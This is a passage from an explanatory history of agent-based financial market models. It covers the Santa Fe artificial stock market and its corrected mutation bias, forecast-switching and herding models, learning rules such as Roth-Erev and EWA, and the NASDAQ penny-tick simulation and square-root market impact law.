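1. The stock pays a dividend. Its distance from the long-run average is 95% of what it was last period, plus a random shock.
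2. The program describes the market by 12 yes-or-no facts. Six compare the price with the dividend, for example whether the price is above the dividend divided by the interest rate. Four ask whether the price is above its average over the last 5, 10, 100 or 500 periods. The last two are always "yes" and always "no", and serve as controls because they carry no information.
3. Each trader looks through its own 100 forecasting rules for those that match these facts, and combines the forecasts of the most accurate ones.
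4. The program finds the price at which traders together want to hold exactly 25 shares.
5. Next period's price and dividend show how good the forecasts were, and each trader updates the accuracy scores of the rules that matched.

A rule has a condition and a forecast. The condition is a string of 12 symbols, one per fact, where 1 means true, 0 means false and # means "don't care". For example, the condition `####1#1#####` applies when the price is above the dividend divided by the interest rate and also above its five-period average. The forecast has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and predicts that next period's price plus dividend will be *a* times this period's, plus *b*. If *a* is 0.96, *b* is 0, the price is 100 and the dividend is 10, the rule predicts a total of 105.6. Holland called a collection of competing if-then rules like these a classifier system.

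A trader who forecasts *F* for next period's price plus dividend wants to hold (*F* − (1 + *r*)*p*)/(*λσ*²) shares, where *p* is the price, *r* the interest rate, *λ* the trader's risk aversion and *σ*² the variance of the forecast. Suppose there are only two traders and two shares, *r* is 10% and *λσ*² is 2. If one trader forecasts 114 and the other 110, then at a price of 100 the first wants (114 − 110)/2 = 2 shares and the second wants none, so the market clears. In the full model the forecasts also depend on the current price, but the program can still find the clearing price by solving one simple equation. The auctioneer of standard theory sets prices the same way, so the Santa Fe market departs from textbook finance only in how traders form expectations.

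From time to time, a genetic algorithm replaces each trader's 20 worst rules. It favours accurate rules as parents and slightly penalises rules for every 0 or 1 in their conditions, so that a condition should survive only if it helps. Some new rules are copies of one parent with a few random changes, called mutations. Others are crossovers, which take each symbol at random from one of two parents. Traders therefore learn which of their rules to trust faster than they acquire new ones.

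### Slow and fast learning

If all traders have rational expectations, the equilibrium price depends only on the current dividend. The best forecast is then the same whatever the 12 facts are, so traders gain nothing by attaching conditions to their forecasts. As a check, Arthur and colleagues first forced every trader to use the equilibrium forecast, and the program reproduced the equilibrium.

They then let traders learn at two speeds, with 25 runs of 250,000 periods at each. When the genetic algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average, the price soon settled close to the equilibrium and traders mostly stopped using past prices. When it ran every 250 periods, small bubbles and crashes appeared, and volatility and trading volume came in bursts. Trading volume was about three times as high as under slow learning. Conditions based on past prices spread among the traders' rules and showed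 no sign of disappearing even after a million periods.

Arthur and his co-authors concluded that academics and traders were both right, but about different regimes. They thought beliefs about trends could sustain one another. If several traders happen to have rules that predict a rise whenever the price is above its recent average, they all buy at those times, and their buying helps make the forecast true.

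The model resembled real markets only qualitatively. Fast learning raised excess kurtosis from 0.01 to 0.34, which LeBaron, one of the model's builders, describes as much lower than that of actual daily or weekly returns. The standard deviation of returns barely changed, from 2.1002 to 2.1007, so the model did little to explain why prices move more than fundamentals do.

The paper also calls it an open question why volatility clusters. It conjectures that a successful new forecast changes the market, which leads other traders to switch rules, and so on in small and large avalanches. In support, it reports that clustering grew stronger when traders updated their accuracy scores faster. Axtell and Farmer go further and write that the model showed the cause to be shifts between trend followers and traders who watch dividends.

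### A bias towards complicated rules

Arthur and his co-authors varied the parameters and the learning method, and concluded that the complex regime was not an artefact of their design. Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, found that part of the regime was an artefact of the mutation step. LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer (1999) had described this step in detail in *Time series properties of an artificial stock market*, and believed that it left the average number of # symbols unchanged. Mutation changed a selected 0 or 1 to a # two-thirds of the time, while a selected # became a 0, became a 1 or stayed a # with equal probability.

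Suppose 1,000 symbols mutate, of which 30 are 0s or 1s, which carry a condition, and 970 are #s, which do not. About 10 of the 30 still carry a condition afterwards, while two-thirds of the 970, about 647, become 0s or 1s. Mutation therefore raises the number of conditions from 30 to about 657, whether or not they are useful, and it stops adding conditions on balance only when half of all symbols carry one. Other parts of the program kept the actual share below about 5%. But fast learning meant more frequent mutation, and so more conditions based on past prices. The greater number of these conditions was the main evidence that trend-following had emerged.

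Ehrentreich wrote a mutation step that left the number of conditions unchanged on average. Traders then eventually stopped using conditions altogether at every learning speed, as Marimon and Sargent would have expected. But when Ehrentreich gave them a dividend that rose and fell in a regular pattern, they adopted conditions and forecast better as a result, which showed that they could use them.

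The correction also changed prices. The table gives averages over 25 runs for the part of price movements that the previous price and dividend do not explain. The third column of figures is the share of runs in which a standard test detected clustered volatility. The test would detect it by chance in about 5% of runs.

| Version | Periods between runs of the genetic algorithm | Excess kurtosis | Clustered volatility detected | Trading volume | Correlation with previous period |
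|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 0.072 | 44% | 0.355 | 0.036 |
| Corrected | 1,000 | 0.004 | 20% | 0.244 | 0.011 |
| Original | 250 | 0.320 | 100% | 0.706 | 0.007 |
| Corrected | 250 | 0.001 | 40% | 0.271 | 0.014 |
| Corrected | 20 | 0.050 | 48% | 0.876 | 0.029 |
| Corrected | 1 | 9.046 | 100% | 1.359 | 0.491 |

When traders replace rules at the original speeds, the corrected market has practically no fat tails. The fat tails return when traders replace rules much faster, which is why Ehrentreich calls the Santa Fe team "almost right, but for the wrong reason". This seems generous, because the only speed in the table that gives very fat tails also makes price movements strongly predictable from one period to the next, and real price movements are not.

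The bias also affected later work. Joshi, Parker and Bedau, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, had used the Santa Fe market to argue that each trader earns more by following trends, although all would earn more if nobody did. In the corrected market, Ehrentreich found that trend-following gave only a slight advantage, which disappeared after the early periods. His later book, *Agent-Based Modeling*, suggests that trend-following might instead persist because unprofitable trading rules can survive when selection among rules is weak.

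Learning traders do not always produce realistic prices. Chen and Yeh (2001) built a market whose traders evolved whole forecasting formulas. Its returns were statistically independent from one period to the next, as if the market were efficient, although the traders did not believe it was.

### Brock and Hommes: switching between two forecasts

The Santa Fe market has 25 traders and 2,500 evolving rules, which makes its behaviour hard to explain. William Brock and Cars Hommes kept its demand formula but reduced the number of forecasts to a handful, and to two in one version, so that they could analyse the model mathematically.

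Let *x* be the gap between the price and the fundamental value, the price that expected dividends alone would justify. Fundamentalists predict that the gap will be zero next period, and pay a cost *C* each period to learn the fundamental value. Trend followers pay nothing and predict a gap of *g* times the last one they saw. Traders can sell short, meaning that they sell borrowed shares, and their holdings add up to zero. The market then clears when

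(1 + *r*) *x*ₜ = *n*ₜ *g* *x*ₜ₋₁,

where *n*ₜ is the share of traders who follow the trend. If that share is large enough for *n*ₜ*g* to exceed 1 + *r*, the gap grows, and otherwise it shrinks or stays the same.

Traders choose between the two forecasts by looking at recent profits. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, give the rule as

share using forecast *h* next period = exp(*β*Π*ₕ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*β*Π*ⱼ*),

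where Π*ₕ* is the recent profit from forecast *h* and the sum runs over all the forecasts. The parameter *β* is the intensity of choice. If it is zero, traders ignore profits and split evenly. The larger it is, the more of them move to whatever has just earned most.

In a numerical example, *r* = 10%, *g* = 1.2, *C* = 1, *λσ*² = 1 and *β* = 4, there are no random shocks to dividends, and the price has been 3 above its fundamental value for three periods. It stays there only if 11 out of 12 traders follow the trend. Holding an overpriced share loses 0.3 a period, because the extra 3 would have earned 10% interest elsewhere. A trend follower expects the price to be 3.6 above its fundamental value, holds 3.6 − 3.3 = 0.3 shares and loses 0.09. A fundamentalist expects the price to return to its fundamental value, sells 3.3 shares short and gains 0.99, but pays 1 for information and so loses 0.01.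 The difference of 0.08 is small, but it raises the proportion of fundamentalists from 8% to 1/(1 + exp(−4 × 0.08)), or about 58%. With only 42% of traders following the trend, the gap between the price and its fundamental value falls to 0.42 × 1.2 × 3/1.1, or about 1.4.

Short sellers make large profits from that fall. Almost everyone then becomes a fundamentalist, and the gap nearly disappears. But when the price is close to its fundamental value, traders gain nothing by paying to know that value, so about 98% go back to following the trend. Any small gap then grows by about 7% a period until the next collapse. If *β* had been 0.5, only 62% would have followed the trend, and a small gap would have shrunk by about a third each period.

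With these numbers, the price returns to its fundamental value if *β* is below about 2.4. Between 2.4 and 3.3, it can settle at a constant distance above or below that value. Beyond 3.3, it no longer settles at either level, and at higher values of *β* the fluctuations can become chaotic: they never repeat, and even the smallest difference in starting prices eventually leads to a different history. Brock and Hommes called this a "rational route to randomness" because the market becomes less stable as traders respond more strongly to profits. Arthur and his co-authors cited the model as independent support for their complex regime. An advantage of the model is that anyone can check where the instability comes from.

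### Lux and Marchesi: moods and herds

In 1999, Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi published a model in *Nature* that puts more weight on imitation. Its traders are fundamentalists, optimistic trend followers or pessimistic trend followers. Optimists buy and pessimists sell, and they change mood according to the majority opinion and recent price movements. Traders also switch between trend following and fundamentalism depending on how their profits compare. The price rises when there are more buyers than sellers.

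Lux and Marchesi's model produces returns with fat tails and volatility clustering, even though changes in the fundamental value are normally distributed and have neither. The direction of returns is almost unpredictable. Most of the time, fundamentalists keep the price near its fundamental value, but when enough traders happen to follow trends, the market becomes unstable and volatility surges until they switch back to trading on fundamentals.

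### What matching the stylised facts established

These models showed that returns can have fat tails and clustered volatility even when the news does not. Lux and Marchesi's model shows this most clearly, because they chose the news themselves. This makes the findings of Cutler and his co-authors less mysterious, since a market can move sharply on days without major outside news. The models also showed that learning leads to rational expectations only under some conditions, so economists can't assume that it will.

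Switching between forecasts, herding and the constant invention of new rules can all produce bursts of volatility, and later modellers also produced them through investors' borrowing. Reproducing the patterns of real markets therefore did not reveal which mechanism causes them. Ehrentreich's correction showed that a realistic pattern can also come partly from a programming choice with no economic meaning. He found the problem only because the Santa Fe team had shared their code.

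The decisive parameters were also hard to observe. LeBaron points out that nobody specified the length of a period in the Santa Fe market. Fast learning means new rules about once a year if a period is a day, but several times a week if it is a minute. No one could therefore say which regime real traders should be in, and LeBaron thought this sensitivity to learning speed might be a critical weakness of the whole approach. The intensity of choice poses the same problem until someone estimates it from data. If modellers choose such values because they produce realistic returns, those returns no longer test the model. Choi and Choi complain that the field long confused this kind of calibration with validation.

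LeBaron stopped working on the Santa Fe market in 1997 and designed a new one. He calibrated its dividends to actual financial data and gave wealthier traders more influence on the price.

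## How agents were made to learn, 1991 to 2019

The Santa Fe market settled down or produced bubbles depending on how fast its traders learned, and nobody had measured how fast real traders learn. In 1991 Arthur suggested taking such values from experiments. He used data on people's repeated choices, published by psychologists Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller in 1955, to set the parameters of a simple learning rule so that simulated agents learned much as the people had.

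Rational expectations gives a modeller one way to specify forecasts, but there are countless ways to be less than fully rational. Thomas Sargent called this the wilderness of bounded rationality. A modeller who is free to pick any learning rule can probably find one that gives the desired result. Robert Lucas's remedy, suggested in 1986, was to compare the rules with the behaviour of people in laboratory economies.

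### Learning alone or copying others

Tesfatsion lists five families of learning methods.

| Family | How the agent learns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive reinforcement | Repeats what has paid off | Roth-Erev |
| Belief-based | Predicts what others will do and responds to that | Fictitious play, experience-weighted attraction |
| Anticipatory | Estimates how an action now affects later rewards | Q-learning |
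| Evolutionary | Keeps, recombines and alters successful rules | Genetic algorithms |
| Connectionist | Adjusts the links in a network of simple units | Neural networks, deep learning |

The modeller also has to decide whether agents learn from their own experience, which is called individual learning, or by copying others who do well, which is called social learning. Evolutionary methods can represent either. If each rule in a population belongs to a different firm, a successful rule spreads because other firms imitate it. If each firm has its own population of rules, as each of the Santa Fe traders did, it learns only from its own experience.

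Nicolaas Vriend showed in 2000 that a simulated market can look more or less competitive depending on whether firms learn from their own experience or copy each other. In a simple example, two firms have costs of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If each makes 30 units, the price is 40, each earns 900, and neither can gain by changing its output alone. If one firm raises its output to 36, the price drops to 34, and that firm earns 864 while its rival earns 720. A firm that learns from its own experience would go back to 30, because it earned more there. But a rival that copies whichever firm earned more would also raise its output to 36. Continued imitation pushes output up until the price is close to 10 and almost no profit is left. An economist would therefore find that the firms had market power if they were simulated as individual learners, but not if they were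 simulated as imitators.

### Roth-Erev reinforcement learning

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, wanted a rule consistent with two old findings from psychology: people and animals tend to repeat choices that turned out well, and they learn quickly at first and more slowly later. In their rule, an agent has a propensity *q*ₖ for each action *k*, and chooses that action with probability *q*ₖ / Σ*ⱼ* *q*ⱼ. After an action earns a payoff *x*, every propensity changes to

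(1 − *f*)(*q*ₖ + *E*ₖ),

where *f* is a small rate of forgetting. *E*ₖ is (1 − *ε*)*x* for the action taken, *εx*/2 for the action on either side of it, and zero for all others. The parameter *ε* keeps agents experimenting with actions close to those that worked.

In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer demands a share of 10 and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer can demand any whole number from 1 to 9, its propensities are equal and add up to 10, *ε* is 0.05 and *f* is zero. If it demands 7 and the responder accepts, the propensity to demand 7 rises by 6.65, from 1.11 to 7.76, and those for 6 and 8 rise by 0.175 each. The propensities now add up to 17, so the probability of demanding 7 again is 7.76/17, or 46%, up from 11%. If they had already added up to 500, the same payoff would have raised the probability only to 12%,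 so learning slows as the propensities grow.

Roth and Erev compared the rule with experiments on three games in which theory predicts that one player gets most or nearly all of the gain. People played each game ten times against changing opponents. In a market game run in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, up to nine buyers bid for one object. By the tenth round, between almost 40% and over 70% of bids were at the highest possible prices, as predicted. People also learned to play as predicted in a game about contributing to a public good. But in the ultimatum game, run in the same four countries, the most common demand was at first half the money in all four. By round ten it was still half in the United States and Slovenia and had risen only to 60% in Israel.

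Much like the people, the simulated players moved quickly towards the prediction in the market game and stayed far from it in the ultimatum game. When Roth and Erev started them from the first-round behaviour in each country, the differences between countries grew, much as they had among the people. The likely reason for the ultimatum result is that, under the rule, a responder who turns down a tenth of the money gives up very little and so is slow to learn to accept, while a proposer who demands nine tenths and is refused loses a lot and soon learns to demand less.

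Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, collected every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium requires players to randomise. They predicted behaviour in each experiment using a learning model with parameters estimated from the others. Even a one-parameter version of the model predicted behaviour better than equilibrium did.

### Experience-weighted attraction

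A Roth-Erev proposer who earns 7 never considers that the responder might have accepted 8. Belief-based learners do consider what they could have earned. In fictitious play, for example, a player assumes that the opponent will go on making each move as often as in the past, and chooses the best reply. Camerer and Ho (1997), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two approaches. In their rule, usually called EWA, each action has an attraction *A*ₖ, and the agent also keeps a measure of its experience, *N*:

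new *N* = *ρN* + 1

new *A*ₖ = (*φNA*ₖ + *w*ₖ*π*ₖ) / new *N*

Here *π*ₖ is what action *k* earned or would have earned. The weight *w*ₖ is 1 for the action taken and *δ* for the others, and *φ* and *ρ* control how quickly past experience loses influence. The agent chooses *k* with probability proportional to exp(*λA*ₖ), the formula Brock and Hommes used for switching between forecasts. If *δ* and *ρ* are zero, the rule is a form of reinforcement learning. If *δ* is 1 and *ρ* equals *φ*, agents behave exactly as in a version of fictitious play that gives older moves less weight.

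If *δ* is 0.5 and the proposer, having demanded 7, finds out that the responder would have accepted any demand up to 8, the payoff term is 7 for the demand it made, 4 for a demand of 8, 3 for a demand of 6 and zero for a demand of 9. People in the ultimatum experiments could not find this out, so Roth and Erev avoided rules that require that information.

Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to experiments on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, games in which players try to coordinate, and contests to guess a fraction of the average guess. They estimated the parameters on part of the data and predicted the rest. The estimates of *δ* were around 0.5, so people learned from payoffs they had missed, but less than from those they received. EWA generally did better than either of the approaches it combines, although belief-based learning sometimes did best. Reinforcement often fitted the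 first part of the data better than belief-based learning but predicted the rest worse, which is a good reason not to judge a learning rule by its fit alone.

### Imitation in the cobweb market

Lucas and Sargent both advised the doctoral work behind *Genetic algorithm learning and the cobweb model* (Arifovic, 1994). The cobweb model is the farmers' market described earlier, where prices can swing ever more widely if farmers expect last period's price to repeat. In 1989, Wellford ran twelve such markets, each with five people and lasting 30 periods. Prices fluctuated and did not stay at the equilibrium. They fluctuated more in the supposedly unstable markets, but did not explode even there.

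In the social version of Arifovic's model, each of 30 firms has a string of 30 zeros and ones that encodes how much it produces. Every period, a genetic algorithm like the one the Santa Fe traders use updates the strings. Copying the more profitable strings represents firms imitating successful rivals, and crossover and mutation represent new ideas. One version adds a step that Arifovic calls election. The program calculates what each new string would have earned at last period's price, and a firm adopts the string only if it would have earned more than the strings it came from.

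With election, output and prices converged to the rational expectations equilibrium, even in markets where price swings would have grown if firms had expected last period's price to repeat. The firms didn't forecast prices or calculate marginal costs. Without election, prices kept fluctuating throughout every 200-period run.

Arifovic concluded that the algorithm captured several features of Wellford's data better than three other rules did. Under one of those rules, firms expect the average of all past prices, and this also avoids the explosion, so the lack of an explosion does not show that people were imitating one another. The result also depends on election, which Arifovic justified on the grounds that firms try out ideas on paper before they act. This is plausible but is not based on observing Wellford's participants.

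### An electricity auction

In the late 1990s governments were opening electricity markets to competition and worried that generators would push up prices. Nicolaisen, Petrov and Tesfatsion (2000), in *Market Power and Efficiency in a Computational Electricity Market*, simulated an auction that matches the highest bidder with the cheapest seller at the midpoint of their offers, then matches the next pair in the same way, and so on. They measured a trader's market power by how far its profit exceeded what it would earn in competitive equilibrium.

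In one of their nine markets, three generators with costs of $11, $16 and $35 per megawatt-hour could each supply 40 megawatt-hours. Six buyers wanted 10 megawatt-hours each. Two could resell the electricity for $37 per megawatt-hour, two for $17 and two for $12. At the competitive price of $14, the cheapest generator would sell everything it had to the four buyers with the highest resale prices and make a profit of $120. But if everyone makes honest offers in the auction, the two buyers who can resell at $37 pay (37 + 11)/2 = $24, and the generator makes $320. Although supply is twice demand, the expensive generators' spare capacity doesn't help the buyers, because nobody trades with those generators.

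When the traders learned, the keenest buyers cut their bids to about $24 and the generator raised its ask to about $15. The midpoint is $19.50, better for the buyers than $24 but still well above $14. Because both sides had learned to bargain, the buyers could not undo the advantage the pricing rule gave the generator. Across the nine markets, the same traders nearly always came out ahead under three settings of a reinforcement rule. The pattern was similar in an earlier study where traders imitated one another through a genetic algorithm.

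The learning rule did affect efficiency, in the sense Gode and Sunder used. Efficiency was at least 90% in almost all the markets with reinforcement learning but much lower with imitation, because traders copied others whose costs or resale prices were different from their own. (In Vriend's market, the firms had identical costs.)

The original Roth-Erev rule could also reduce efficiency. A trader who fails to trade earns nothing, so all its propensities shrink in the same proportion, the probabilities don't change, and it learns nothing from the offer that nobody accepted. Nicolaisen and colleagues replaced the rule with one that makes such an offer less likely next time. They had already been using the new rule by accident, while early versions of their paper said that the program used the original. Two of their three settings had experimentation parameters of 0.97 and 0.99, far outside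 the range of 0.02 to 0.30 that fits human data. Their finding about market power is convincing mainly because it held despite these changes, but they warned that learning might matter more under other auction rules.

### Forecasting prices in the laboratory

Cars Hommes and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam asked people directly what they expected, rather than inferring it from their behaviour as the economists in these studies did. In their learning-to-forecast experiments, typically six participants predict the price of an asset for about 50 periods, and a computer trades on their behalf and calculates the price from their forecasts. Participants see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the other participants' forecasts or the equation used to calculate the price. They earn more when their forecasts are more accurate.

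In an experiment published in 2009, Heemeijer, Hommes, Sonnemans and Tuinstra compared two kinds of market with an equilibrium price of 60. In one, as in the cobweb model, high forecasts lowered the price. In the other, as in a stock market, they raised it. An average forecast of 50 gave a price of about 69.5 in the first kind and 50.5 in the second, apart from a small random shock. Participants in the first kind saw that their forecasts were badly wrong and soon corrected them, and the price settled near 60 within a few periods. In the second kind, a shared mistake was almost self-fulfilling. Participants' forecasts quickly became similar, but the price often wandered slowly around 60 or stayed away from it.

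In earlier experimental asset markets in Amsterdam, all run under the same rules, some prices had converged slowly, some had kept oscillating, and others had oscillated and then settled. These markets included computer traders that pulled the price towards its fundamental value, which was 60 in most of the markets. When Hommes and colleagues removed these traders, bubbles in some markets took the price to the experiment's upper limit of 1,000.

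To explain how one design could give such different outcomes, Mikhail Anufriev and Hommes built a model in which agents switch between four rules. Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues (2021) cite it in *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* among the rules of thumb that modellers have developed for financial agents. The right-hand column below gives each rule's forecast if the last two prices were 50 and then 55, the rule's last forecast was 52 and the average price so far is 50.

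| Rule | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 65% of the last price plus 35% of the last forecast | 53.95 |
| Weak trend | Last price plus 0.4 times the last change | 57 |
| Strong trend | Last price plus 1.3 times the last change | 61.5 |
| Anchor and adjust | Midpoint of the average price and the last price, plus the last change | 57.5 |

Agents move towards rules that have recently forecast well, according to the same exponential formula as in Brock and Hommes's model. In the standard version, only a tenth of agents reconsider their rule each period. If prices start with a strong trend, trend followers do well and attract others, who then prolong the trend. The anchor rule handles turning points better and keeps oscillations going. In markets that start quietly, the rules give similar forecasts and the price converges.

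This model has a better claim to realism than the Santa Fe traders' rules, because Anufriev and Hommes based its four rules on forecasts that people had made. But they chose the rules after seeing how people behaved in these markets, so reproducing the three patterns is only a weak test. The model's later fit to the markets of the 2009 experiment is stronger evidence.

### Games that learners don't solve

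Arifovic's firms and many of the laboratory markets reached equilibrium. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017, final version 2019), Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer asked how often learners do so across all possible two-player games.

Pangallo and colleagues base their method on best replies. Suppose a thief wants to be on whichever of two streets the guard is not watching, and the guard wants to be where the thief is. The thief moves, the guard follows, the thief moves back, and the cycle repeats forever. In other games, the players reach an equilibrium, a pair of moves that are best replies to each other. A game can contain both. If it has one cycle in which each player uses two moves, and one such equilibrium, Pangallo and colleagues estimate the chance of ending up in the cycle at 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds.

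The researchers generated 1,000 games with random payoffs, in which each player had 20 possible moves, and ran six learning rules on each game from 100 starting points. The rules included reinforcement learning, fictitious play, experience-weighted attraction (EWA) and one in which players tried to anticipate what their opponent would learn. When the researchers grouped games by their cycles and equilibria, the estimate accounted for more than 75% of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge, but it is much less reliable for any single game.

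Cycles become more common when players have more moves and when what is good for one tends to be bad for the other. With ten moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, 97.3% of games have at least one cycle. With 30 moves and uncorrelated payoffs, 84% do. Players who fail to converge typically move chaotically rather than following the cycle.

Pangallo and colleagues conclude that equilibrium is usually an unrealistic assumption for complicated, competitive games, provided that real games resemble random ones. Real games may differ from random ones, as real ecosystems seem to. The biologist Robert May showed in the 1970s that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, yet many real ones have lasted a long time, and ecologists are still working out why. Auctions and exchanges may also differ from random games because people design them, perhaps in ways that avoid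 cycles. And even when individual strategies never settle, the totals they produce can be steady, like attendance in Arthur's bar model.

People seem to have more trouble reaching equilibrium in games that learning rules predict to be unstable. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, had people play two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move called Dumb. In equilibrium, players choose Dumb half the time in both versions, but learning should lead them to that equilibrium in only one. When stakes were high, people playing the unstable version were further from equilibrium and chose Dumb less often than those playing the stable version. They still chose it far more often than the learning theory's prediction of zero.

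### A way out of the wilderness?

Experiments have ruled out some learning rules, at least in some situations. People in unstable cobweb markets don't simply expect last period's price, and people in ultimatum games don't immediately play the theoretical equilibrium. In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong find it hard to take a learning model that fits one experiment seriously until someone has applied it to other games. Erev and Roth's predictions across experiments meet that standard, and they are strong evidence that some learning rules are better than others.

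But no learning rule has predicted behaviour best in every experiment. Nyarko and Schotter, in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, asked players what they expected their opponents to do, and found that a model using these answers predicted their moves far better than either Roth-Erev or EWA. Such a model is of limited use in a simulation, which has no human players to ask. Mohlin, Ostling and Wang studied a game won by the player who chooses the lowest number that nobody else chooses. Neither reinforcement nor belief-based learning could explain how people played, but imitation of winning numbers could. Modellers therefore still have to choose a rule by deciding which experiment their market most resembles.

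Lucas's remedy is easier to apply to some agents than to others. A trader in an electricity auction makes similar decisions every day and soon sees the results, much like a participant in a laboratory experiment. A household may choose a mortgage or a pension only a few times, and wait decades to find out whether it chose well. Ten or even a hundred rounds of a laboratory game are little evidence of how such a household learns. The remedy is mostly unavailable for these agents, and the best a modeller can do is try several plausible learning rules and see which results hold under all of them. In the electricity auction, the finding about who had market power would hold, but the finding about efficiency would not.

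## 2000 to 2022: models of trading rules, financial contagion and housing

Around 2000, financial institutions began to use agent-based models for practical decisions. An exchange planning a new trading rule has no record of how traders behave under it, and banking crises are too rare for regulators to learn much from past ones. A simulation lets them test the rule or study a crisis in advance, but it only helps if the simulated agents react roughly as real ones would.

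### NASDAQ's move to pennies

In the late 1990s, prices on the American stock market NASDAQ moved in steps of an eighth or a sixteenth of a dollar. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, ordered a switch to one-cent steps. NASDAQ had just faced a lawsuit alleging collusion, and Axtell and Farmer write that its managers were keen not to let a rule change harm the market as well. The managers commissioned a simulation from a company called BiosGroup.

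Outkin (2012), in *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market*, describes a model he helped to build. Investors and market makers trade a single stock whose true value changes at random. Market makers are dealers who post a price at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell. Investors have only a noisy estimate of the stock's value, while market makers also learn from the flow of customers' orders. The team wrote some strategies by hand and let others develop through neural networks or reinforcement learning. NASDAQ supplied records that identified the market maker behind each trade, which researchers rarely get. The team used these records to work out how particular market makers set their quotes, and reproduced some of the simpler strategies with a precision of 60 to 70%.

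The model's main warning was about traders the team called parasites. A parasite improves on the best current quote by one tick, the smallest step allowed, and adds little to the supply of shares on offer, as Outkin explains in *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (2019). If a market maker bid $20 for a share when the tick was a sixteenth of a dollar, a parasite had to bid $20.0625 to get ahead. With a one-cent tick, $20.01 is enough, so getting ahead costs less than a sixth as much. In simulations with many parasites, prices strayed further from the stock's true value as the tick shrank.

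NASDAQ introduced penny prices over six weeks from 12 March 2001. *Validation*, a chapter of Darley and Outkin's book on the project (2007), compared six predictions with the results. The table is based on Outkin's later summary.

| Prediction | Outcome according to Outkin |
|---|---|
| Prices reflect the stock's value less well | Strong but indirect evidence |
| Trading volume rises by 15% to 600% | Not among the confirmed predictions |
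| Effects on investors' wealth are ambiguous | Some types of investor did not benefit |
| Market makers change strategy abruptly | Unambiguous support |
| Spreads cluster at certain values more often | Significant clustering of quotes |
| Parasites do better | More traders stepped in ahead of customers' orders |

In 2019 Outkin counted five of the six predictions as correct but did not say which one was wrong. It was probably the prediction about volume, which is missing from his 2012 list of successes even though it gave a very wide range.

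The score of five out of six overstates the model's success. The prediction of an "ambiguous" effect on wealth was hard to get wrong, and abrupt changes of strategy had already shown up in data from 1997, when the tick fell from an eighth to a sixteenth of a dollar. The modellers also scored the predictions themselves. The prediction about parasites is the most impressive, because it was specific and followed from a mechanism in the model, and NASDAQ's economists supplied the evidence for it.

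The accusations of collusion had rested partly on the clustering of NASDAQ's spreads at certain values. The simulated spreads clustered too, although nobody had programmed the dealers to collude. Like Schelling's grid, the simulation proves only that a pattern can have an innocent cause.

### The square-root law of market impact

Other modellers left out most of the institutional detail and concentrated on the order book. Most exchanges run a continuous double auction, in which a trader can submit two kinds of order. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and stays in the order book until someone takes it or the trader cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. In *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction*, Smith, Farmer and colleagues give an example in which sellers offer 200 shares at $60 and another 300 at $60.25. A market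 order to buy 250 shares takes all 200 at $60 and 50 at $60.25, so the next buyer has to pay $60.25.

A pension fund that wants a million shares would push the price up a long way if it bought them all at once. It therefore splits its purchase, known as a metaorder, into many small orders. On average, a metaorder for *Q* shares raises the price by

Δ = *Kσ*√(*Q*/*V*),

where *V* is the number of shares traded per day, *σ* is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change) and *K* is a constant close to 1. Sales lower the price by the same amount.

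Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues point out in *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) that, under this formula, buying just 1% of a day's volume moves the price by a tenth of its daily volatility. Buying four times as much moves it only twice as far, whereas Albert Kyle's classic 1985 model had predicted that impact would be proportional to size. The time a fund takes to complete its purchase makes almost no difference to the impact, which is also odd.

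The best evidence comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which used eight years of records covering every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The study estimated the power of *Q* separately for 2,299 data points, each a liquid stock in one of two periods, and found an average of 0.489. The same method also gave 0.489 on simulated data in which the power was exactly 0.5, so the small shortfall comes from the method. Estimates for individual traders also centred on one half. *Beyond the square root* (2014) describes impact with a logarithm instead, but the Tokyo data are unusually complete.

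The law would follow if the number of shares on offer rose in a straight line with distance from the current price. Suppose sellers offer 10 shares one cent above the price, 20 shares two cents above, 30 shares three cents above, and so on. A buyer of 100 shares uses up the first four levels, while a buyer of 360 uses up eight. The second buyer moves the price twice as far by buying almost four times as much. In continuous form, if the density of shares at distance *x* is *bx*, the order goes up to the distance Δ at which

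*Q* = ∫₀^Δ *bx* d*x* = *b*Δ²/2, so that Δ = √(2*Q*/*b*).

In Tóth and colleagues' theory, *b* is proportional to *V*/*σ*², which gives the law above. If the density were the same at every distance, impact would be proportional to size.

### Why random orders are not enough

An obvious first test was whether traders who act at random, as in Gode and Sunder's auctions, would produce such an order book. In Smith and colleagues' model, limit orders, market orders and cancellations all arrive at random. When market orders remove few shares compared with cancellations, offers accumulate at the best price and impact is nearly proportional to order size. When they remove more, the book thins out near the price and impact grows roughly as the square root of size. When they remove more still, impact grows even more slowly. Random trading therefore produces a square root only for some settings, whereas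 the real law holds in very different markets. The model also describes the immediate effect of a single order, not the effect of a metaorder.

Random orders also make price changes in this model partly predictable. A rise tends to be followed by a fall, because old orders stay in the book and pull the price back. Anyone could make money by betting on the reversal, and real traders would soon compete that profit away. Smith and colleagues found that the excess movement is short-lived and that prices spread out at the normal rate over long periods, although Axtell and Farmer imply that they never do.

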